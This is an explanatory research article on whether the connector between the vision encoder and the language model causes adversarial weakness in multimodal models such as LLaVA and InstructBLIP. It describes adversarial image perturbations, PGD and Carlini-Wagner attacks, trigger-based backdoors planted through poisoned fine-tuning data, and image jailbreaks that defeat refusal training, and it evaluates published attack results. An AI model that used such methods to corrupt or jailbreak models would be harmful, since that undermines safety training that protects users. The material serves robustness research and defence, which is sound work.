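# Is the Vision-to-Language Connector the Weak Point in Multimodal Model Robustness?

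## How images reach a language model

A multimodal language model accepts other kinds of input besides text, most often images. Many such models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually pretrained on captioned images, turns an image into a list of feature vectors. A small trained module called the connector, also known as a projector or an adapter, converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes the answer. Some designs have no separate connector. An attacker can make these models fail by altering an image very slightly, and researchers disagree about which part causes these failures. The connector has drawn particular suspicion because of how the parts fit together and how developers train them.

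### One image, step by step

Much of the research uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, later that year. LLaVA-1.5 connects an image encoder from the CLIP family, which was trained to match images with captions, to Vicuna, an open chatbot model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The sizes below are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

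The software first pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes. The encoder divides the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors together through 24 layers, where each vector picks up information from the others. The encoder then outputs 576 feature vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Each feature vector describes a patch in its surroundings, so the vector for a plain grey patch of an elephant can also reflect the rest of the animal.

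Vicuna represents every piece of text, a word or part of a word, as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Vectors of 1,024 numbers do not fit, and even if they did, the language model would have no use for them, because nothing in its training on text has tied them to any meaning. The connector has to solve both problems. In LLaVA-1.5 it is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with two layers:

$$h_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

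Here $z_i$ is the encoder's feature vector for patch $i$, and $h_i$ is the visual token that goes to the language model. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), $W_1$ maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and $W_2$ maps 4,096 to 4,096. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed offsets. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, which is what the original LLaVA had. Adding the second layer, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, raised accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, from 46.8 to 47.3 percent.

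The formula contains only one patch index because an MLP connector processes each patch separately, using the same weights. The connector cannot compare patches or leave any out, and it turns 576 input vectors into 576 output vectors. Any comparison between parts of the picture has to happen in the encoder or the language model.

The software then places the 576 visual tokens in one sequence with the vectors for the user's words. From this point the language model has no separate channel for pictures. Its 32 layers process both kinds of vector with the same weights, and it generates the answer one token at a time:

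$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

The probability of an answer $X_a$ of length $L$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on the image $X_v$, the instruction $X_q$ and the answer so far. Word vectors come from a fixed table with one row per vocabulary entry, but visual tokens can take any value and can lie far from the text vectors. This distance is called the representation gap. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the average image token was almost at right angles to the average text token at the input to a 743-billion-parameter language model.

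### Connectors that compress

The other classic connector is the Q-Former (short for Querying Transformer), which Li, Li and colleagues at Salesforce Research presented in *BLIP-2* (2023). It starts from 32 vectors, called queries, which are learned in training and are the same for every image. In an operation called cross-attention, the module scores how well each query matches each of the encoder's feature vectors, turns the scores into weights, and adds the weighted average of the features to the query. The same queries therefore produce different results for different images. The queries also exchange information among themselves, and the two operations alternate through the module's layers. A final linear layer converts the 32 resulting vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors.

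The Q-Former discards much of the image encoder's output. With the CLIP encoder in BLIP-2, it reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues call the module an "information bottleneck" and consider this an advantage, because the language model no longer has to handle irrelevant visual detail. The Q-Former is also much larger than LLaVA's MLP, with 188 million parameters against about 21 million, and its pretraining used 129 million images.

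*The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides connectors into compressed and uncompressed. A compressed connector produces a small, fixed number of tokens regardless of how many vectors the encoder supplies, while an uncompressed one produces a number proportional to its input, such as the same number, half or a quarter. By this definition, a connector can merge neighbouring patches and still count as uncompressed. InternVL3.5, for example, merges each two-by-two block of patches, reducing a grid of 1,024 to 256 tokens.

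Some newer models feed visual information into the language model at more than one point. According to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), Qwen3-VL has one module that compresses the visual tokens and a further set of layers that injects visual information partway through the language model. Most of the evidence about connectors comes from LLaVA and Q-Former models, and it may not apply to a connector divided in this way.

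### Two stages of training

Developers assemble these models from parts that already exist. The encoder and the language model arrive with their training done, and in LLaVA only the connector starts from scratch. Training then runs in two stages, with these figures for LLaVA-1.5:

| | Stage 1: alignment | Stage 2: instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 558,000 image-caption pairs | 665,000 instruction examples |
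| Vision encoder | frozen | frozen |
| Connector | trained | trained |
| Language model | frozen | trained |
| Time on eight A100 chips | about 6 hours | about 20 hours |

In the first stage, the model receives an image with a request to describe it briefly, and the training program computes an error that is larger when the model assigns the true caption a lower probability. The program propagates this error back through the language model but updates only the connector. Because the language model's weights stay fixed, the connector has to produce vectors that lead the language model to output the right words. Liu and colleagues describe this stage as "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM".

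The second stage trains the language model as well as the connector, using instructions paired with answers. The tasks include answering questions about pictures, reading text on signs and book covers, and locating objects. The data also contains about 40,000 conversations without images. The encoder stays unchanged, so LLaVA-1.5 inherits whatever weaknesses CLIP had.

Models differ in which components are trained. BLIP-2 keeps the language model frozen, and its successor InstructBLIP tunes only the Q-Former, its connector, on instructions. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues suspected that this choice helps explain why InstructBLIP gives one-word answers to requests for detail. The Q-Former's few output vectors would have to control the length of the reply, and the module may lack the capacity to do so. They also blamed ambiguous prompts, but ran no test that separated the two causes.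 The paper is still an early example of researchers attributing a model's failure partly to its connector.

People who adapt a finished model to a new task sometimes train only the connector, because this takes little compute. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* uses this setting throughout.

It is reasonable to suspect the connector because it is small, briefly trained, and every visual signal passes through it. In LLaVA-1.5 it holds about 0.3 percent of the model's weights. Its first training stage takes six hours on half a million captions, while the encoder and language model took far more effort to train. The connector's position is weaker evidence than it looks, because a disturbance that begins in the encoder also appears in the connector's output, however well the connector works. Small size doesn't obviously make it fragile either, since a simple function has fewer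 ways to go wrong than a deep network.

### Perturbations, backdoors and refusals

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. For an image $x$, it is an array $\delta$ of the same shape, and the model receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Computers usually store pixel values in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which try to make the model's answer incorrect, from targeted attacks, which try to produce a specific answer chosen by the attacker. An attack is end-to-end if the attacker computes the perturbation from the whole model's output error, propagated back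 through the language model, connector and encoder.

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to find such a change. It calculates how a tiny shift in each pixel would affect the error, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps the attack, and brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. It then repeats these steps. The method needs access to the model's weights, or to those of a similar enough model.

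A backdoor gets into the model earlier, during training. It is planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger, such as a coloured patch, a layer of noise or the look of an oil painting. The attacker slips a small number of doctored examples into the fine-tuning data, each pairing an image that contains the trigger with the output the attacker wants. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of how backdoors work inside connectors, writes the result as two conditions:

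$$f(x, q) = y, \qquad f(\mathrm{Tr}(x), q) = y_{\mathrm{bkd}}$$

Given a clean image $x$ and a question $q$, the model $f$ gives the normal answer $y$, but it gives the attacker's answer when the image contains the trigger. Tests that use only clean images therefore don't reveal the problem.

Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of good replies or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answer people have preferred. In LLaVA-style models, the language model typically receives this training on text, before developers attach an encoder. An input that gets the model to comply with a harmful request despite this training is called a jailbreak.

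### How the question arose

Within a few months in 2023, several groups showed that altered images could defeat models whose language component had been through alignment training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ran end-to-end attacks on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 (which uses a Q-Former) and LLaMA-Adapter. The attacks made the models produce toxic text in every case, while their text-only attacks on Vicuna succeeded at most 8 percent of the time. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, called image input a "weak link" because pixel values, unlike words, can vary almost continuously and in many dimensions.

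Carlini and colleagues successfully attacked LLaVA with much smaller image changes than the other models required, at an average distance of 0.86 from the starting image against 2.5 to 3.9. This raised the question of where the extra vulnerability comes from, which they left to future work. They wrote that small design decisions alter the ease of attack by as much as tenfold, though their own averages suggest a factor of three to five. The comparison can't identify the source because LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 had different encoders as well as different connectors, and LLaVA's makers had fine-tuned the language model while MiniGPT-4's had frozen it.

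Ordinary users are also at risk if a third party has tampered with the picture. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that feeds image features into extra layers of its language model. They scored its captions by their overlap with human ones. Perturbations of up to 1/255, which viewers can hardly see, cut the score from 84.0 to 9.6. At 4/255 it fell to 1.7, below the score of about 3.0 that human captions get when randomly assigned to images.

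End-to-end attacks like these show that a model fails but reveal little about which component is responsible. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) presented an attack that needed access only to the vision encoder, which suggested that the encoder might be the weak point. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues complained that security research still concentrated on encoders and language models and largely overlooked the connector. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) seeks to improve robustness by building hardened encoders into LLaVA, while *ProjLens*, also from 2026, calls the connector "a distinct bottleneck of vulnerability".

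## What would show that the connector is the weak point

The claim that the connector is a "bottleneck of vulnerability" could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. The connector might enlarge small image perturbations before they reach the language model, or it might lose or distort information. Altering the connector alone might be enough to corrupt the model. Safety training on text might also stop applying at the connector. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a connector that doesn't enlarge perturbations could still be an easy place to plant a backdoor.

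| Claim | Measurement | Control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connector enlarges perturbations | Relative change in the vectors before and after it | Random noise and harmless edits of similar size | Attacks succeed although the relative change stays the same or shrinks |
| It loses or distorts information | Accuracy of a small classifier that reads the vectors before and after it | Equal classifier size and training data on both sides | Equal accuracy on both sides |
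| Altering it alone corrupts the model | How often a trigger works after poisoned training of the connector only | A connector with clean training; equally small parts elsewhere | The trigger does not work unless other parts change too |
| Text safety training stops applying there | Unsafe rate for the same requests as text and as images | Typed requests before and after visual training; a reading test | No difference, or an equal rise for typed requests |

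### Relative gain

Raw distances before and after the connector are not comparable. A connector that doubled every vector would double every perturbation too, and the perturbation would be no larger in proportion to the picture's own signal. Relative gain avoids this problem. It is the relative change after the connector divided by the relative change before it:

$$G=\frac{\|C(v+d)-C(v)\|\,/\,\|C(v)\|}{\|d\|\,/\,\|v\|}$$

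Here $C$ is the connector, $v$ is the encoder's feature vector for the clean image, $d$ is the change that the perturbation causes in $v$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length. The connector enlarges the change if the gain is above 1 and shrinks it if the gain is below 1.

For a linear connector, $C(v)=Wv$, the gain has a ceiling. The matrix $W$ stretches some directions more than others. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector, and its smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the least. So $\|Wd\|\le\sigma_{\max}\|d\|$ and $\|Wv\|\ge\sigma_{\min}\|v\|$, which gives

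$$G=\frac{\|Wd\|}{\|d\|}\cdot\frac{\|v\|}{\|Wv\|}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

If $W$ is invertible, $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero and the ceiling is finite. Mathematicians call this ratio the condition number. In *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?*, Moler (2017) derives the same bound for the reverse problem of recovering the input from the output, and calls the ratio a "relative error magnification factor".

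Take $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.5)$, which triples the first number and halves the second, and $v=(1,4)$. The output is $(3,2)$. Two changes of equal size then have very different effects:

| Change in $v$ | Relative change before | Change in output | Relative change after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 9.7% | (1.2, 0) | 33.3% | 3.43 |
| (0, 0.4) | 9.7% | (0, 0.2) | 5.5% | 0.57 |

$W$ can multiply the relative size of a change by at most 3/0.5 = 6, but for this particular $v$ the most is 3.43. The factor can reach 6 only if the clean vector lies entirely in the direction that $W$ shrinks. With $v=(0,4)$, for example, a change of (0.4, 0) is 10% of the clean vector's length before $W$ is applied and 60% after.

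An MLP connector is not linear, so this ceiling does not strictly apply to it. Its fixed offsets can cancel part of the clean output, making the same change relatively larger, and GELU makes the amount of stretching depend on the input. *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) gives the general formula $\|v\|\,\|J(v)\|/\|C(v)\|$, where the Jacobian matrix $J(v)$ lists how fast each output number changes with each input number. This is the worst gain at one image for very small changes. For the larger changes that real attacks cause, researchers have to measure the gain by running the connector on both the clean and attacked images.

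Whether a perturbation appears to grow can also depend on how distance is measured. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) tracked attacks through image classifiers. In the convolutional layers, it found amplification by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors, but not by normalised Euclidean distance.

A high gain may also occur without any weakness in the connector. If the feature vectors of all images share a large common part, a connector that shrinks this part increases the relative size of every difference between images, including the difference between a cat and a dog. The control is needed to rule out this explanation. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) computed the relative change at each layer of an image classifier for attacked images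 and, for comparison, for images with random noise.

### From a larger change to a wrong answer

Even a gain well above that of random noise does not show that the answer will change, because the language model may not respond to changes in the direction that the connector amplifies. Suppose, in the example above, that the language model answers "cat" whenever the second output number is above 1.9, and "dog" otherwise. The change (0.4, 0) has a gain of 3.43 and moves the output from (3, 2) to (4.2, 2), so the answer stays "cat". The change (0, −0.4) has a gain of only 0.57, but it moves the output to (3, 1.8), so the answer becomes "dog".

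Liao and colleagues found something similar when they compared two networks for cleaning up attacked images. At the smaller of two perturbation budgets, the first network's output differed from the original images by 0.014 on average, and the second's by 0.036. But the classifier got only 20.0 percent of the first network's images right, compared with 51.4 percent of the second's.

Whether the answer changes depends on the margin $m$, the gap between the model's highest and second-highest output scores. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) shows that if a network stretches changes by at most a factor $L$, a change of size $\epsilon$ cannot alter the top choice when $\epsilon L < m/\sqrt{2}$. For a multimodal model, $L$ has to cover the encoder, the connector and the language model together. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against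 adversarial examples* (2018) states that multiplying the factors of successive components gives a valid bound on $L$. This bound can be far too large, because the direction that one component stretches most may not be the direction that the next component stretches most.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) calculates such factors for the eight layers of an image classifier. They range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. The paper cautions that large bounds do not imply that successful perturbations exist, whereas small ones rule them out. A low bound for the whole model would therefore show that it is robust, but a high gain in the connector would not be enough to show that the connector is the weak point.

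A more direct test is to undo the enlargement. Researchers can take the change that an attack causes in the visual tokens, shrink it to the relative size it had before the connector, and pass the result to the language model. If the attack still succeeds, it did not depend on the enlargement.

### Lost or only rearranged

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, propose two measures of what happens to information in the connector. The first, neighbour overlap, is the share of an image's $k$ most similar images in a collection that stay the same when similarity is calculated from the connector's vectors instead of the encoder's. For the second, reconstruction, they train a network to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output and record the error for each patch.

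Overlap can be low even when no information is missing. In the worked example, the point (1.5, 4) is 0.5 from $v$, and (1, 5) is 1 away. After the connector, those distances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the nearest neighbour has changed. Yet multiplying by the inverse of $W$ recovers the original coordinates exactly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use "information loss" in a broad sense that includes such rearrangement.

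Reconstruction is a more literal test of whether the connector loses information. A large error could still come from a poor reconstruction network, so the network used had more capacity than the connectors. The error also counts every detail equally, even though a model can lose some details, such as the texture of a wall, without its answers getting worse.

A more telling test for robustness compares how well a small classifier predicts the right answer for attacked images from the encoder's vectors and from the connector's. If it succeeds on the encoder's vectors but fails on the connector's, the connector has lost the information or made it hard to read. If it fails on the encoder's vectors, the damage probably happened before the connector. If it succeeds on both but the model still answers wrongly, the information reached the language model, which failed to use it.

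### Sufficient, necessary and to blame

Making a model fail by attacking one part shows that the attack is sufficient for failure, but not that the part is necessary for failure or causes the failures seen in ordinary attacks.

Activation patching, a method for locating behaviour inside a network, can test separately whether a set of internal values is sufficient for a behaviour and whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes both tests. To test sufficiency, a researcher saves values from a clean run and inserts them into a corrupted run to see whether the correct behaviour returns. To test necessity, the researcher inserts corrupted values into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two results can disagree. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but corrupting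 A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

When applied to a connector, this method produces a positive result in both directions, whether or not the connector is the weak point. In LLaVA, the language model receives a picture only through the 576 visual tokens. If a researcher inserts the clean image's tokens into the attacked run, the language model computes exactly what it would have computed for the clean image and gives the right answer again. Inserting the attacked tokens into a clean run likewise makes the attack work. Both would happen even if the encoder had done all the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a late component taken from a clean run has already received clean input from everything before it.

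Replacing the connector's weights is more informative than replacing its output. Researchers can keep the encoder and the language model, train a different connector between them, and attack the new model from scratch. If the new model fails far less often, the old connector mattered. The other parts become the more likely cause if every connector fails about equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls evidence strong when several interventions agree: restoring a component brings the behaviour back, removing the component destroys it, a simpler substitute preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

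Comparing published models is a poor substitute for such swaps, because the models often differ in several parts at once, as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 do. Even after a careful swap, two LLaVA models with different connectors end up with different language models, because the language model adapts to its connector in the second training stage. Freezing the language model removes this difference, but then the training no longer follows LLaVA's recipe.

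Some evidence already suggests that small perturbations don't need a connector to succeed. Szegedy and colleagues tested networks that only classified images and found a successful perturbation for every image they tried. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider robustness to small perturbations still largely unsolved.

With backdoors, the main question is whether poisoning the connector is sufficient, because an attacker needs only one way in. Comparing the connector with other parts still matters, because if poisoning an equally small part of the language model works just as well, the connector is only one of the model's weak points.

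Refusals are harder to trace to one part. If a model declines a typed request but complies when the same words arrive as a picture, the connector may be producing vectors that refusal training never covered. Visual fine-tuning may also have weakened refusals throughout the language model, in which case typed requests will get more unsafe answers than before the fine-tuning. Poor reading lowers the number of unsafe answers, since a model can't comply with a request that it can't read. Scoring can inflate that number. Rando and colleagues point out that automated judges, which are language models that rate answers for harm, often count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

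### Rules for a fair attack

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. To tell which, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to first state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. They should then use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific model under test with full knowledge of how it works. An existing attack with default settings is not enough, because its designers tuned it on other models. Even attempts at adaptive attacks are often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests, and broke every one.

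One common reason is gradient masking. Projected gradient descent relies on the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and in some models the gradient is useless even though successful perturbations exist nearby. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient no longer indicates how to increase the error. A connector that keeps only the highest-scoring visual tokens could have the same effect by accident, and would then look more robust than an MLP. The usual remedy is to run the real module on the forward pass but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

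Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs: an attack that uses no gradients does better than one that does, a single large step beats many small ones, a larger perturbation budget doesn't help, or some images survive an unlimited budget. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing such checks doesn't prove robustness.

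Comparisons also need matched budgets, starting with the same limit on pixel changes for every model. Preferably, they should test several limits, because a ranking at 2/255 may not hold at 8/255. A change added directly to the connector's input has no size in pixels, and perhaps no permitted image could produce it. Attacks on the encoder and the connector should therefore both change pixels and differ only in where they compute the error.

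The attacks being compared must also use the same amount of computation. AttackBench, a test system described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), counts every forward and backward pass through the network, so that no attack benefits from extra restarts. Each attack must also get enough steps that doubling them would not make it more successful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The software can affect the results more than the model does. Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack scored 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another, on a scale where 100 percent matches the best known results.

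An attack may also optimise the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues found that the testers of some defences had used a loss function so loosely tied to attack success that even a perfect search could have failed. This is a particular risk with language models, where attackers often maximise the probability of a compliant opening phrase rather than that of a harmful answer.

An attack on one component can do better than an end-to-end attack without showing that the component is the weak point. Tramèr and colleagues recommend looking for a component whose failure is enough to break the whole system, because attacks on it can be simpler and easier to optimise. With equal pixel budgets, every perturbation that an encoder attack finds is also available to the end-to-end attack, so if the encoder attack does better, the end-to-end attack has missed perturbations that it could have found.

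Carlini and colleagues recommend calculating success rates from the best attack on each image. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, each scores 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all of them. The same researchers also recommend reporting accuracy on clean images. This matters for connectors because one could resist perturbations simply by discarding most of the detail in every image.

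## Attacking the encoder and the connector separately

Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder and the connector by attacking the same model twice with pixel changes of the same size, varying only the point at which the attack measured its progress. They did this for models with Q-Former and MLP connectors, and concluded that compressed connectors such as the Q-Former add a serious weakness while uncompressed ones such as the MLP add none. They advise developers to choose an uncompressed connector where security matters. The evidence against the Q-Former is real but uneven, and most of the damage occurs even when the attack does not target the connector. The attacks on the MLP models were too weak to show that those models are safe.

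### One model, two targets

Neither attack looks at the model's answer. Each pushes a set of internal vectors as far as it can from the values they have for the clean image. The encoder attack maximises the average squared difference at the encoder's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VE}}=\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(V_{ij}-V'_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $V$ holds the encoder's feature vectors for the clean image and $V'$ those for the altered one. $I$ is the number of vectors, and $J$ is how many numbers each one contains. The connector attack maximises the same quantity for the connector's output, $P$ and $P'$:

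$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VLP}}=\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(P_{ij}-P'_{ij}\right)^2$$

The connector attack's gradient runs back through the connector and then the encoder, while the encoder attack's gradient runs only through the encoder. Both attacks start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search would have no direction to move in.

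Zhang and colleagues reason that a connector adds a weakness if and only if attacking it does more harm than attacking the encoder. They scored the models on 2,000 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs, each question answered by ten people. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it.

Zhang and colleagues searched for perturbations using two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed limit on pixel changes, but weighs the distance it gains against a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and the scores barely varied.

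| Model | Connector | Clean | PGD on encoder | PGD on connector | CW on encoder | CW on connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | Q-Former | 72.43 | 43.51 | 34.15 | 41.02 | 15.85 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | Q-Former | 71.86 | 43.57 | 31.01 | 41.50 | 11.52 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | Q-Former | 75.53 | 44.94 | 41.48 | 43.58 | 40.17 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | Q-Former | 68.22 | 42.02 | 36.96 | 39.95 | 33.95 |
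| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP | 77.31 | 69.30 | 71.21 | 65.79 | 67.53 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MLP | 78.56 | 70.55 | 72.91 | 67.23 | 69.89 |

The connector attack did more harm than the encoder attack on all four InstructBLIP models, and slightly less on both LLaVA models.

### How much the connector adds

In the InstructBLIP models, attacking the encoder alone causes much of the loss that attacking the connector does. With FlanT5-XL under PGD, the connector attack removes 38.28 points and the encoder attack removes 28.92, about three quarters as many. The ratio is lowest for FlanT5-XXL under CW, where the connector attack removes 60.34 points and the encoder attack removes 30.36, about half as many. For the two Vicuna models, the ratio is between 82 and 90 percent under either method. These ratios do not measure how much each part contributes to the loss, because the damage from an encoder attack also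 passes through the connector, and a better encoder attack would raise them.

The extra harm from attacking the connector depends heavily on the language model. Under PGD, it is 9.4 and 12.6 points with the two sizes of Google's FlanT5, but only 3.5 and 5.1 points with Vicuna. The gap is wider under CW, with 25.2 and 30.0 points for FlanT5 and 3.4 and 6.0 for Vicuna. All four models have the same encoder and Q-Former design, so the design alone cannot explain the large figures. They differ in the language model and in the Q-Former's weights, which were trained to fit each language model.

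FlanT5 may simply handle unusual input vectors poorly. The score of 11.52 is consistent with this. Many VQA v2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that ignored the picture should still get a fair number right. A score this low suggests that the altered visual tokens hid the picture's content and also disrupted FlanT5's ability to answer questions.

The set-up favours the connector attack because InstructBLIP's Q-Former receives the question along with the image. The connector attack can therefore concentrate on whatever the question leads the Q-Former to pick out, while the encoder attack has no access to the question. The CW penalty may also favour the connector attack. If distances at the connector's output are numerically larger than those at the encoder's, the same penalty restrains the connector attack less and allows bigger pixel changes. The PGD columns are a fairer comparison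 because both attacks have the same budget, but they do not include the most dramatic scores.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who has the encoder but lacks the connector's weights, and knows only what type of connector the model uses. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute connector, either borrowed from a related model or trained from scratch with a different language model, and hopes the perturbation also works on the real connector. The table gives average scores for the four InstructBLIP models, which average 72.0 on clean images.

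| Connector used in the attack | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|
| None (encoder attack) | 43.5 | 41.5 |
| One substitute trained from scratch | 40.4 | 40.3 |
| Three substitutes trained from scratch | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| The model's own | 35.9 | 25.4 |

The encoder attack alone removes about 30 points, and adding a single substitute connector removes only 3.1 more under PGD and 1.2 more under CW. The FlanT5 models also no longer collapse with a substitute. When the attacker uses the Q-Former from the Vicuna-7B version, CW leaves FlanT5-XXL at 35.38 instead of 11.52. Zhang and colleagues are right that an attacker needs very little knowledge of the connector to do serious harm, but the main reason is that the attacker has access to the encoder.

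In one case, PGD did more damage with a substitute connector than with the model's own. It lowered the Vicuna-7B version to 39.76 when it used the Q-Former of the Vicuna-13B version, but only to 41.48 when it used the 7B version's own Q-Former. The attack on the true connector must therefore have missed some harmful perturbations, and pushing the visual tokens further doesn't always make the answers worse.

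The attack's success also depends on how the substitute connector was trained. BLIP-2's training begins with three tasks. A substitute trained only to write captions was almost as useful to the attacker as one trained on all three (the models scored 40.7 and 40.4 respectively under PGD). One trained only to judge whether a caption matches an image left the models at 48.2, which is worse for the attacker than using no connector.

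A Q-Former can help an attacker even when the target model doesn't contain one. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a partly trained Q-Former to guide their attacks and outperformed encoder-based methods even on LLaVA models. A Q-Former may therefore be useful to attackers partly because it identifies the image features that matter for language, whichever connector the target model uses.

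### A stronger attack without a weaker connector

Zhang and colleagues' test can also count against a connector that protects the model. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, the attacker's budget allows moving either the first by 3 or the second by 2, and the connector passes on only the second. The encoder attack maximizes the change in the encoder's output, so it moves the first number, which has no effect on the answer. The connector attack moves the second number by 2 and may change the answer. The test would then indicate that the connector adds a weakness, even though it blocks the larger change.

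If we replace the connector with one that passes on both numbers unchanged, the two attacks become identical, so by the test the connector adds no weakness. But the language model now receives a change of 3 instead of 2.

Because the Q-Former discards much of the encoder's output, some gap between the two attacks is likely, whether or not the module is fragile.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues averaged the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B in blocks, leaving 144 tokens and then 36, close to the Q-Former's 32. With 36 tokens, the clean score was 73.09, and PGD reduced it to 66.72 through the encoder and 67.30 through the connector. The encoder attack was still slightly stronger, so having few tokens is not enough to make the connector attack stronger. The gap between the attacks narrowed under PGD, from 1.91 points to 0.58, as expected if discarding detail favours the connector attack.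 But it widened slightly under CW, from 1.74 to 2.15.

Zhang and colleagues take the control as proof that the Q-Former's architecture is at fault, but the control rules out only one explanation. Averaging treats every part of the image alike, whereas a Q-Former selects what to keep, takes the question into account, has many layers and goes through its own pretraining. Any of these differences could still explain the result.

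### Is an MLP model safe?

Attacking LLaVA's MLP did no more damage than attacking its encoder. This also held for four versions of LLaVA-1.6, where PGD with MLPs from LLaVA-1.5 did 0.3 to 3.1 points less damage than the encoder attack. LLaVA also lost far fewer points than InstructBLIP under every attack. Only the comparison with InstructBLIP would mean that an MLP model is safe, and it has two problems.

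First, the two families differ in more than the connector. LLaVA-1.5 uses a different CLIP-type encoder from InstructBLIP, and its language model was trained on images, while InstructBLIP's stayed frozen. Under PGD, the encoder attack alone lowers the InstructBLIP models' scores by 26 to 31 points and the LLaVA-1.5 models' scores by 8. Any of these differences could produce that gap.

A broader comparison gives no sign that the type of connector determines how vulnerable a model is. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a general-purpose stand-in for the connectors of unknown models, so that attacks computed on one CLIP encoder would carry over to others. They tested the attack on seven open models at a budget of 16/255. Two use a Q-Former, one uses another compressed connector and four use an MLP. On VQA v2 questions, all seven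 lost between 26 and 35 percent of their clean accuracy. The Q-Former models lost 30 and 35 percent, and the MLP models covered that whole range.

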